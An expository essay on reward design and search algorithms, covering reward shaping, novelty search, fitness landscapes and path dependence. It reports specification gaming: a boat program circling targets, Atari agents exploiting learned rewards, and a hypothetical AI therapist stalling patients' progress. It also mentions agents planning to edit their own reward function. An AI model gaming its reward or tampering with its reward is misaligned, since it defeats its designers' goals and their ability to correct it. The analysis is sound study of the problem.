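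An agent that could always find the behaviour that maximises its reward would produce the best possible result if its reward were the designer's own measure. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents therefore gain nothing from a different reward. Their planning experiment is consistent with this, but it covers only one small world.

Finding the optimal reward takes a lot of computation. For the world with boxes, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards, each over many simulated lives. They also chose the features that a reward could depend on, such as how recently an agent had taken an action, based on what they expected to be useful. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) reduced the need for this kind of search by adjusting the reward while the agent was running.

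The approach also requires a measure of success that the designer can compute. Food eaten in a simulation can be computed, but most targets that people use proxies for can't. If the measure F is itself a proxy, the agent only gets better at raising that proxy, as with difference rewards.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who can't test thousands of rewards can add a bonus for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. A careless bonus can lead a program to collect the bonus without reaching the goal. A program steering a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to drive in circles, where it kept hitting the same targets and never finished the lap. Another program, learning to ride a bicycle, received a reward for moving closer to its goal and circled the goal indefinitely.

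Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

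[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

If the potentials are bounded, every term in the total bonus cancels except −Φ(s₀). The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on the policy, so the bonus changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and the best policy with the bonus is also the best without it.

Suppose a position near the goal has a potential of 10, a distant one has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Moving closer gives a reward of 9, and moving away again gives a penalty of 10. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and the round trip has a total reward of 0. If the designer instead gave a reward of 10 for approaching and a penalty of 10 for retreating, each round trip would have a total reward of 1. With no penalty for retreating, the total would be 10.

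Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number may make a worse policy look best. This fits the finding by Skalse and colleagues that almost every pair of different rewards is hackable. A potential-based bonus avoids this problem because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, which also means it can't repair a faulty reward.

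These bonuses are also less useful to an agent with a permanent limitation. Singh and colleagues cite Wiewiora's proof that adding them is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates, which learning gradually replaces. The forgetful bird needs a reason to explore throughout its life, and a bonus that leaves its best plan unchanged can't provide one. The bird's faulty model would still lead it to the same plan, and it would get stuck again.

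### Selecting rewards by the matches they win

DeepMind trained teams of agents at two levels to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which each team tries to bring the other's flag back to its own base. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the method in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019). The researchers wanted agents that won matches, but the result of a five-minute match shows little about which of an agent's thousands of actions helped.

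The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and the agent learned to maximise these rewards. They compared the agents in a population of 30 by how often each one won. An agent that did much worse than another copied the better agent's network and internal rewards, with some random changes.

An agent might put so much weight on tagging opponents that it neglected the flag. It would then lose matches, and its rewards would probably disappear from the population. The researchers didn't have to know the right weight for each event in advance, or keep it the same throughout training.

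A simpler agent that learned by self-play from a fixed set of shaped rewards was weaker than the full system. It also lacked other parts of that system, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from selecting the rewards.

### Computing a reward from fitness

Searching for rewards this way requires one learning process inside another. The search is even harder when many agents evolve together, because each agent's best strategy depends on what the others do. Evolution slowly aligns rewards with fitness, but the other agents keep changing which behaviors improve fitness.

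Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, propose to skip the outer search and compute each agent's reward directly from the success of its genes. At every time step, agent i receives

r_i = Σ_j k(g_i, g_j)

The sum runs over all living agents, including i, and k is the fraction of genes that two agents share. For example, an agent with 32 genes receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 if its only relatives are two living children that each share 16 of those genes. Just before an agent dies, it receives a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will exist in later time steps, discounted by how far in the future they are. An agent therefore has a reason to help its relatives survive even when it gains nothing else.

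Abrantes and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where agents gather food, attack one another and reproduce. In a version where offspring were exact genetic copies of their parents, agents first learned to attack everyone they met. As they got better at finding food and began to reproduce, violence within families increased. They then learned to recognise and spare relatives. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food, which shortened the average lifespan but increased the population.

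The researchers compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a distribution of network weights towards those that score well. Agents trained with the new reward formed larger populations and lived longer than those trained with CMA-ES. When families from both methods shared a world, the CMA-ES families soon died out. CMA-ES was a weak baseline, because it wasn't designed for worlds in which the other agents are also learning.

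The new reward always favours the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, but Abrantes and colleagues don't claim it is the best reward for learning. For some of their main results, they used a denser version that gives agents more frequent guidance. This fits the findings about limited learners, since even a reward computed from fitness may need changing before agents can learn from it efficiently.

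The method works only in simulations, because it requires counting every living agent's genes. In these experiments, the genes only identified relatives, and the agents' behavior came entirely from learning. The designer is also only guessing that reproductive success will lead to the target.

### Treating means as ends

Rewards for water, open boxes and exploration all treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can lead to the worst possible outcome, even when the reward for the means is small.

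Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental state, which costs 1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which pays a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves on earns

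ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97. Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and gives the agent a proxy reward of M/20, or 5, for each step in the instrumental state, instead of −1. Staying there forever then earns an average of 5 per step, while continuing to the goal earns only 1.03 per step, because the agent then spends about 100 steps trying to leave the common state again. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

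| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward per step for going to the goal | 8.75 | 1.03 |
| Proxy reward per step for staying at the means | 5 | 5 |
| What the agent does | goes to the goal | stays at the means |
| True reward per step | 8.25 | −1 |

The same bonus is harmless if the agent can return to the goal often enough. In this example, it does harm only when ε is below 1/19. When ε is 0.01, any reward above 0.99 for the means stops the agent from going on to the goal, even though the reward for the goal is 100.

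Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. Some states offer a high reward but are hard to revisit. Others have little value in themselves but are easy to revisit and help an agent reach a high reward.

People can create such proxies without intending to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike vegetables and eat them for their health. A program that learns rewards from people's choices can confuse these two reasons. The usual method assumes that people compare only the rewards they receive along the way, but they may also be thinking about what comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under this method, a program that learns from comparisons of single steps can treat each state's *value*, the future reward it makes possible, as an immediate reward.

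In the three-state example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, by this measure the instrumental state is worth 97 more than the common state, and the goal is worth 99 more. The program would therefore learn that reaching the instrumental state is nearly as good as reaching the goal, and the reward would not encourage it to leave that state.

The same values would do no harm as potentials in a shaping bonus. The agent would gain 97 once, on entering the instrumental state, and nothing more for staying there. It would lose 99 on returning to the common state after reaching the goal, so repeating the loop would earn no net bonus. A designer who knows which states are useful can therefore speed up learning by rewarding changes in value, but rewarding the value itself at every step can mislead the agent.

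Ibarz and colleagues (2018) observed something similar when they trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high where a human player would expect to score soon. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved back and forth beneath a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

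Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment practise resisting a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If the program is rewarded for each short success, and cured patients leave, it could get the most reward by never letting patients move past the first exercise.

Their theorem about small bonuses covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general result to future work. The Atari games are better evidence that the problem can arise in practice, but they don't show how common it is.

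### Whether anything still corrects the reward

The rewards for water and for the instrumental state share a flaw, since an agent can collect either without reaching the goal. They led to different results because Singh and colleagues scored each reward by how much food the animal ate, and rejected those that made it drink too much. Someone who scored the three-state agent by its true reward would also see that it earned −1 when it could have earned 0.97, and could remove the bonus. A reward that differs from the goal is safer when a higher-level process still measures success and can change the reward.

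A single check before release may not be enough. Suppose a designer tests the bonus of 5 in a world where ε is 0.1. The agent goes to the goal, and the reward passes the test. If ε later falls to 0.01 and the agent is still learning, it will learn that staying at the means now yields a higher training reward. The true reward will then fall to −1, and no one will notice unless they are still measuring it.

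The correction also has to come in time. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post about AI safety, describes agents that choose plans using learned estimates of how good each plan is. After an agent carries out a bad plan, the reward can correct those estimates for next time. But if the plan is to edit the reward function itself, a correction afterwards is too late.

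## Local optima and measures that point the wrong way

A measure can rank the best candidate first and still be a bad guide to finding it. Suppose a robot has to reach the exit of a maze, and its designer scores it by how close it ends up. No robot that fails can outscore one that reaches the exit, so the measure would correctly pick the winner from a finished list. But a robot in a dead end just behind the exit scores higher than one that has started along the longer route that leads out. A search that keeps the higher scorers will discard the robots whose descendants could have reached the exit.

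### Climbing a fitness landscape

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. Each possible genotype is a location, genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours, and height is fitness. Programmers use the same picture for any set of candidates and any score. The simplest search is *hill climbing*, which moves to higher neighbours until it reaches a local optimum, or peak, where no neighbour is higher. In *steepest ascent*, every move goes to the highest neighbour. Wright expected most peaks to be poor. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes his warning that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" while innumerable higher ones exist.

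A block of three bits is enough to show the problem. Its score depends only on how many ones it contains, and each move flips one bit.

| Ones in the block | Patterns | Score | Where steepest ascent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 000 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 000 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 111 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 111 |

Steepest ascent reaches the best pattern, 111, from four of the eight starting patterns. Suppose a 30-bit string is made of ten such blocks, and its score is the sum of theirs. From a random start, each block has an even chance of ending at 111, so a run solves all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. The average run scores 25 out of 30, which might look like a good result. A climber that chooses at random among improving moves does worse. From a pattern with two ones, two of the three improving moves lead back towards 000, so the climber solves a block only a quarter of the time and all ten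 about once in a million runs.

The score here is a *deceptive measure*, meaning that improving it leads search away from the best solutions. A block at 000 must pass through scores of 1 and 0 to reach 3. The pattern 011 has the lowest score but is a *stepping stone*, because one more flip produces the best pattern.

Whether a candidate is stuck also depends on which moves the search can make. Someone who knew where the blocks were could try all eight patterns in each and finish in 80 trials. A search without this information might flip each of the 30 bits with probability 1/30. It would then change a given block from 000 to 111 without changing any other bits about once in 67,000 attempts.

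### How interactions multiply peaks

Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows how peaks arise when the parts of a candidate affect one another. A candidate has N bits, and its fitness is the average of N contributions. Each contribution depends on one bit and K others, with a random value for every combination of those K + 1 bits.

If K is 0, each bit has a better setting whatever the others are, so the landscape has one peak and any climb reaches it. If K is N − 1, changing one bit changes every contribution, and neighbouring candidates have unrelated fitness values. A candidate is a peak if it is the fittest among itself and its N neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore

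2^N/(N + 1)

For 20 bits this is 1,048,576/21, or about 50,000. Climbs are also short, because each step up makes it less likely that any neighbour is higher.

The ten blocks have the same structure as an NK landscape with K = 2, since each bit interacts with the two others in its block, although their values aren't random. Each block can end at 000 or 111, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 peaks, only one of which is the best. When K is at its maximum, a candidate's score contains no information about its neighbours' scores, whereas in the blocks it does, but much of that information leads a climber away from the best peak.

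### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, propose to stop rewarding progress altogether and reward candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Their method, novelty search, works as follows:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour. In a maze, this is the point where the robot ends up.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an *archive*, a store of earlier candidates.
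3. Score the candidate by its average distance from them.
4. Add it to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
5. Breed the next candidates from those with the highest scores, and check separately whether any has reached the goal.

The novelty score of candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

where μ_i is its i-th nearest neighbour. Suppose earlier robots in a corridor stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres, and k is 2. A new robot that stops at 4 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. One that stops at 7 metres scores 3.5, even if the exit is at 4. The archive prevents the search from earning novelty again and again by returning to places it has already left.

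Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. A small neural network steered each robot. The same evolutionary algorithm bred the networks in every condition, and only the score changed. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Choosing parents at random |
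|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

The paper reports three successes for rewarding closeness to the goal in the hard maze, but a later passage gives four. With either count, this method did no better than choosing parents at random. In the medium maze, rewarding closeness always succeeded, but it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

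A second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot. Novelty search produced robots that walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres when the search rewarded distance. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that lunges and falls forward gets further than one that makes a first clumsy attempt at a stride, so a search that rewards distance can discard the stride.

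Novelty search, which rewards candidates for doing something new, needs limits on what they can do. In a closed maze, robots soon use up the easy places to stop, so a robot has to get around another wall to end somewhere new. With two outer walls removed, a robot could be rewarded for wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search's advantage over rewarding closeness to the goal was no longer statistically significant.

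Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of a wall can be equally far from the goal, so a useful stepping stone may look like a dead end that the search has already found. Recording a robot's position 200 times during its run, which gave 400 numbers to compare, did little harm. Limiting the archive to the latest 250 entries didn't hurt either, and all 40 runs succeeded.

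### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search doesn't reward refining a behaviour it has already found. Quality-diversity methods add competition, but only between candidates of the same kind. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the designer chooses some features of behaviour and divides their range into cells. The program repeatedly takes a candidate from the archive, alters it and works out which cell the result belongs in. The new candidate enters the archive if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the occupant. A hopping robot therefore competes with other hopping robots, not with the best walker. Some programs that improve coding agents keep archives for a similar reason.

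Suppose the feature for the ten blocks is the total number of ones, which gives 31 cells. An empty cell accepts any string, so the archive fills one flip at a time until it contains the string of 30 ones, usually within a few thousand trials. This works because the chosen feature puts the best string alone in its cell. If the scoring rule were reversed in half the blocks, the best string would have 15 ones and share a cell with about 155 million others, so filling that cell would not guarantee finding it.

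Another approach lets any candidate reproduce if it meets a *minimal criterion*. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, summarise a talk in which Stanley described mazes that evolve alongside the programs that solve them. A program could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one program solved it. Stanley also capped the number of programs that could qualify through any one maze, so they couldn't all qualify by solving the easiest. Both populations grew more complex and diverse, although Stanley acknowledged that the mazes were still only mazes.

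A designer who doesn't know the stepping stones can't tell which minimum score is safe. Suppose a search on the ten blocks starts at 30 zeros, which score 20, and flips one bit at a time. Turning a block from 000 to 111 takes the total from 20 to 19, then 18, then 21. A minimum score of 18 allows this route, though the search still has to find it by chance. A minimum of 19 blocks every route to a higher score.

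### Asking a language model what is interesting

OMNI, Zhang and colleagues' system, first finds the tasks on which an agent is currently improving. It then asks a language model which of them are interesting, given what the agent can already do, and the agent practises those more often. A 2024 follow-up, OMNI-EPIC, also has language models write the code for new tasks and their simulated worlds, so the agent isn't limited to a list prepared in advance.

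A judge like this can recognise that stacking a sixth block is much like stacking a fifth, which a distance formula may miss. But its mistakes become important when dull tasks greatly outnumber interesting ones. If there are 100 dull tasks for every interesting one, and the judge accepts every interesting task and 1% of the dull ones, half of the tasks it accepts will be dull. A program that generates tasks until the judge accepts one is also searching for the judge's errors, as well as for interesting tasks.

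All of these methods replace one proxy with another:

| Method | What it rewards | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Behaviour unlike earlier behaviour | How to describe and compare behaviour |
| MAP-Elites | The highest score in each cell | The score, the features and the size of the cells |
| Minimal criterion | Passing a test | The test and its threshold |
| Language-model judge | A model's opinion | The model and its instructions |

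Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones. In the discussion after his talk, Stanley called diversity a reasonable proxy for interestingness and said people had used it because it was easier to formalise. These proxies avoid the dead ends created by rewarding closeness to a goal, but they can fail in other ways, for example by rewarding robots that wander outside a maze.

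### Do objectives get in the way of ambitious searches?

Stanley, Lehman and Clune have concluded more broadly from this work that objectives become worse guides as they become more ambitious. An objective usually rewards resemblance to the final result. Candidates that resemble the result are probably close to it if it is only a few changes away, but if it is hundreds of changes away, the early steps may look nothing like it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the score therefore contains less information about which way to go when the searcher needs it most. Lehman and Stanley's example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart, so they first have to push their fingers further in to get free.

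Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and could continue from pictures that others had published. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that users reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When researchers then rewarded pictures for resembling the skull, the same evolutionary algorithm failed in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. The pictures that led to the skull didn't look like skulls, so the automated search didn't favor them.

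The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody on Picbreeder had set out to make that skull. Visitors made many pictures, and the researchers chose the target from those that had turned out well. The result shows that some things that are hard to find on purpose are easy to find by accident, but not that a search without an objective would find a particular thing chosen in advance. A fairer test would ask visitors to breed a given picture.

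The mazes are a more direct test because every method had the same goal. Woolley and Stanley repeated the experiment and added an objective that rewarded robots for passing a series of waypoints along the correct route. In the hard maze, the waypoint objective took about 27,000 trials on average, compared with 33,000 for novelty search. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked in only four of 30 runs. So the problem was with rewarding closeness to the exit, and a better objective solved it. Supporters can reply that a designer has to know the route to place the waypoints, and that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal.

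Six people who guided the search by choosing promising robots and asking for novel variations on them needed only about 7,500 trials. They could see the whole maze and knew where the exit was, so their search had an objective. The result still suggests that people notice useful qualities, such as a smooth path, that are hard to write into a score.

Novelty search also becomes less useful as the space of behaviours grows. Woolley and Stanley report that it gets lost in especially large spaces, and the maze with missing walls is a small example. Ambitious goals tend to lie in large spaces, so novelty may be too easy to find in the same cases where objectives are least informative. A good description of behaviour can help, but choosing one takes some knowledge of what matters, for example that a maze robot's location is more important than its speed.

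No search method is best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, all search methods that never test a candidate twice do equally well, because if every assignment is equally likely, the scores seen so far can't help predict the rest. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* shows that, without any assumption about the scores, finding the best string of n bits takes about 2^(n−1) trials. That is half of all strings, or 524,288 trials for 20 bits. The paper calls this result too pessimistic, and real problems usually have some structure. Rewarding closeness and rewarding novelty depend on different kinds of structure, so a designer has to judge which kind a problem has.

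The argument holds only as a warning about distant goals whose stepping stones nobody knows. Even for such goals, someone who would accept any of many useful discoveries has more reason to follow novelty than someone who needs one particular result. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for an objective, and suggest using an objective to refine what novelty search finds.

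### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

Wright's worry about poor peaks remained largely theoretical until biologists could measure many related genotypes at once. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, published in 2023 by Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, reports such a measurement. They chose nine neighbouring positions in the DNA of a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to live, and made nearly every possible combination of letters. Each position can hold any of four letters, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants. They grew the variants together in a low dose of trimethoprim, an antibiotic that inhibits the protein the gene encodes, and measured the fitness of 99.7% of them by how their numbers changed.

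The researchers then studied the largest connected part of the landscape, which contained about 135,000 variants and 514 peaks. A completely random landscape would have had about as many peaks. Only 74 of the peaks were high, and most of the rest were less fit than the ordinary form of the gene. If all peaks were equally easy to reach, a climb would end on a high one about 14% of the time.

In a million simulated climbs from random starting points, 76.5% ended on a high peak. In a more realistic simulation, where several mutants could compete at once, the figure was 73.1%. The high peaks were easy to reach because uphill paths led to them from far more variants. A typical high peak was reachable from 69% of all variants, but a typical low peak was reachable from only 28 variants. On average, a variant had about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and two to low ones. Chance partly determined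 which high peak a population reached.

Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji, which has wide slopes, rather than the Matterhorn. The nine letters encode three amino acids, and the middle one partly explains why the high peaks are so easy to reach. Nearly all working variants had one of two chemically similar amino acids in that position, and 78% of the climbs to high peaks began by acquiring one of them. A single change put most populations on the right slopes. The number of peaks alone is a poor guide to how well a search will do, because it doesn't reflect this kind of structure.

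The result covers a tiny part of one gene, and Papkou and colleagues say that choosing a different part could have given a different landscape. Other measurements are less encouraging. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks in each of three landscapes of DNA sites that help control genes. Only 3% to 8% of the peaks were stronger than the natural site. In a similar landscape for another regulator, *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* found that some high peaks could be reached from 52.5% of variants and others from only one variant.

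### Peaks that are too far away to reach

Papkou's simulated climbs took only five or six steps to reach a high peak. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, challenges an assumption biologists have often made, that populations quickly reach some local peak, even if it isn't a good one. He calls a landscape easy if a population can find a local peak in a moderate number of steps, and hard if even that would take an unreasonable amount of time.

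A known construction shows how a landscape with just one peak can take very long to climb. With three bits, give these strings scores that rise from left to right:

000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110

Each string differs from the next by one bit. All the other strings have lower scores that rise towards 000, so 110 is the only peak. A climb from 000 has one improving move at every step and takes four steps to reach 110, although the two strings differ in only two bits.

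The path for two more bits consists of every string on the old path with 00 in front, then the last string with 01 in front, then every string in reverse order with 11 in front. This makes the path a little more than twice as long. With 61 bits, climbing the path takes more than three billion steps, though the peak still differs from the start in only two bits. The score rises at every step, so an observer would see uninterrupted progress.

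A search that could flip two bits at once would escape this particular trap, but a more general difficulty remains. Kaznatcheev (2013) proves in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that finding a local peak in the NK model is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. This makes it as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of local search problems. No known method solves all of these problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper's 2017 version adds that, on hard rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly, even one that sometimes moves downhill. That would include novelty search if it runs in a reasonable amount of time.

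These results concern the worst cases. The ten blocks have the same pattern of interactions as an NK landscape with K = 2, but steepest ascent never takes more than ten steps on them. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They show that on many landscapes, the time evolution needs to find a target sequence grows exponentially with the sequence's length, even when broad slopes lead towards the target.

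Papkou's and Kaznatcheev's results are compatible. Kaznatcheev's results concern how the time to reach a peak grows as genotypes get longer, and the nine-letter genotypes in Papkou's landscape are too short to show such growth. Kaznatcheev's proofs show that hard landscapes exist, but not that natural genes or engineering problems have them. Nobody can find out whether longer natural sequences have them by measuring every variant, because even 50 letters of DNA have about 10³⁰ combinations.

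## Path dependence and whether repeated runs agree

In a path-dependent search, the final outcome depends on early events, including chance ones. This can happen even when the search never gets stuck at a local optimum and keeps improving. Suppose two runs of the same program design vehicles. One happens to find wheels early and the other legs, and each keeps refining what it has. Both scores keep rising while the designs grow further apart. A designer who saw only one run might take its result for the only good answer.

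### An urn that settles at a random value

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple model of path dependence. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process many times.

The share of red balls settles in every run, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. The first draw moves the share from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. But the share settles at a different value in each run. The sequence red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and any other order of two reds and one blue has the same probability. In general, a given sequence with k red draws out of n has probability

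k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of exactly k red draws is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 99 draws, the urn is equally likely to contain any number of red balls from 1 to 100. As the draws continue, the distribution of the share of red balls across runs approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Early draws largely determine where an urn settles. If the first ball is red, red ends up in the majority three times out of four. After n draws, the variance between runs is n/(n + 2) of its eventual value, so the first ten draws account for 83% of it. Watching one urn for longer gives a more precise estimate of where that urn will settle, but no information about where another would.

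### How a worse option can win

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models a choice between two technologies that, unlike the colours in the urn, can differ in quality. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

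Suppose half the users prefer technology A by 3 points and half prefer B by 6, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. At first, all users choose their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random. If B gets 4 users ahead, even people who prefer A do better with B, so everyone chooses B from then on. If A gets 7 ahead, everyone chooses A. Arthur calls this lock-in. The chance that A gains a lead of 7 before it falls 4 behind is 4/(4 + 7), or 36%.

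The average user would be 1.5 points better off if everyone used B than if everyone used A, but A wins in more than a third of runs. On average, the winner is settled after only 28 users have chosen. The winner's value rises as more people join, so you can't tell from its record whether the other technology would have been better. Without increasing returns, users would keep choosing their favourites, and each technology would end up with about half of them in every run.

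Economists have disputed how often this happens in real markets, usually with the typewriter keyboard as their test case. Paul David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the QWERTY layout became standard because typists learned the layout that offices had and offices bought the one that typists knew. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

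Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that the Navy had not compared its groups of typists fairly, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved. A 1956 government study found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was no better than giving QWERTY typists more practice. Other studies they reviewed found an advantage of a few percent at most for Dvorak's layout.

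In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that path dependence need not be wasteful. History may select one of several equally good outcomes, or one that turns out worse in ways nobody could have foreseen. They count a case as a market failure only if people could have known of a better option and switching to it was worth the cost, and they think proven examples are rare. The keyboard is good evidence that early events matter, but not that they cause large losses. Unforeseeable losses matter more to a designer, because running a search again may reveal a better outcome.

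### A music market run eight times

Nobody can rerun the history of the typewriter, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a small market that they could run several times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", which all started with no downloads. These visitors also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

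The group that saw no counts provided a measure of each song's appeal. Visible counts made success more unequal and made the same song's success vary more from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the site also listed the songs in order of popularity. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but most songs could finish at almost any rank. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another.

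Later experiments tested whether such a market corrects its mistakes. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity ranking partway through, so that new visitors saw the least popular song listed as the most popular. Most songs that were falsely ranked as popular became genuinely popular, and the reverse. The very best songs eventually recovered, but visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a larger one. He found that better options gained ground even when social influence had strongly favoured worse ones.

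A simple model shows why a better song's chance of overcoming a rival's early lead depends on how strongly people respond to popularity. Suppose one song is twice as appealing as another but has 10 downloads to its rival's 90. If the chance of a download is proportional to appeal multiplied by existing downloads, the better song gets the next one with probability 20/(20 + 90), or 18%. This is more than its current 10% share, so it tends to catch up. But the songs are tied only at about 810 downloads each, so an experiment that stopped after a few hundred downloads would end with the worse song ahead.

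If people respond to the square of the download count instead, the better song's chance of getting the next download is 200/(200 + 8,100), or 2.4%, and it falls further behind. It usually recovers only if its share of downloads is above a third. The same applies to a search that chooses which candidates to develop based on how many descendants they already have.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

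In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria go through six to seven generations. It also freezes samples every 500 generations. The populations never mix, so they amount to 12 runs of the same search. All have become much fitter than their ancestor, and Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) found that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations.

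The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. One of the 12 populations evolved the ability to do so after about 15 years, and *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was still the only one after 30. The populations looked similar by the usual measure of fitness, even though only one could use citrate.

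The ability might have required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation that was useful only after certain earlier ones. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* by thawing samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was responsible, early samples should have evolved the ability as often as late ones.

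Blount and his colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often, though still rarely. The team concluded that a mutation that made the innovation more likely had arisen by generation 20,000. Leon and colleagues add that the innovation depended on the population keeping this potential until competition subsided.

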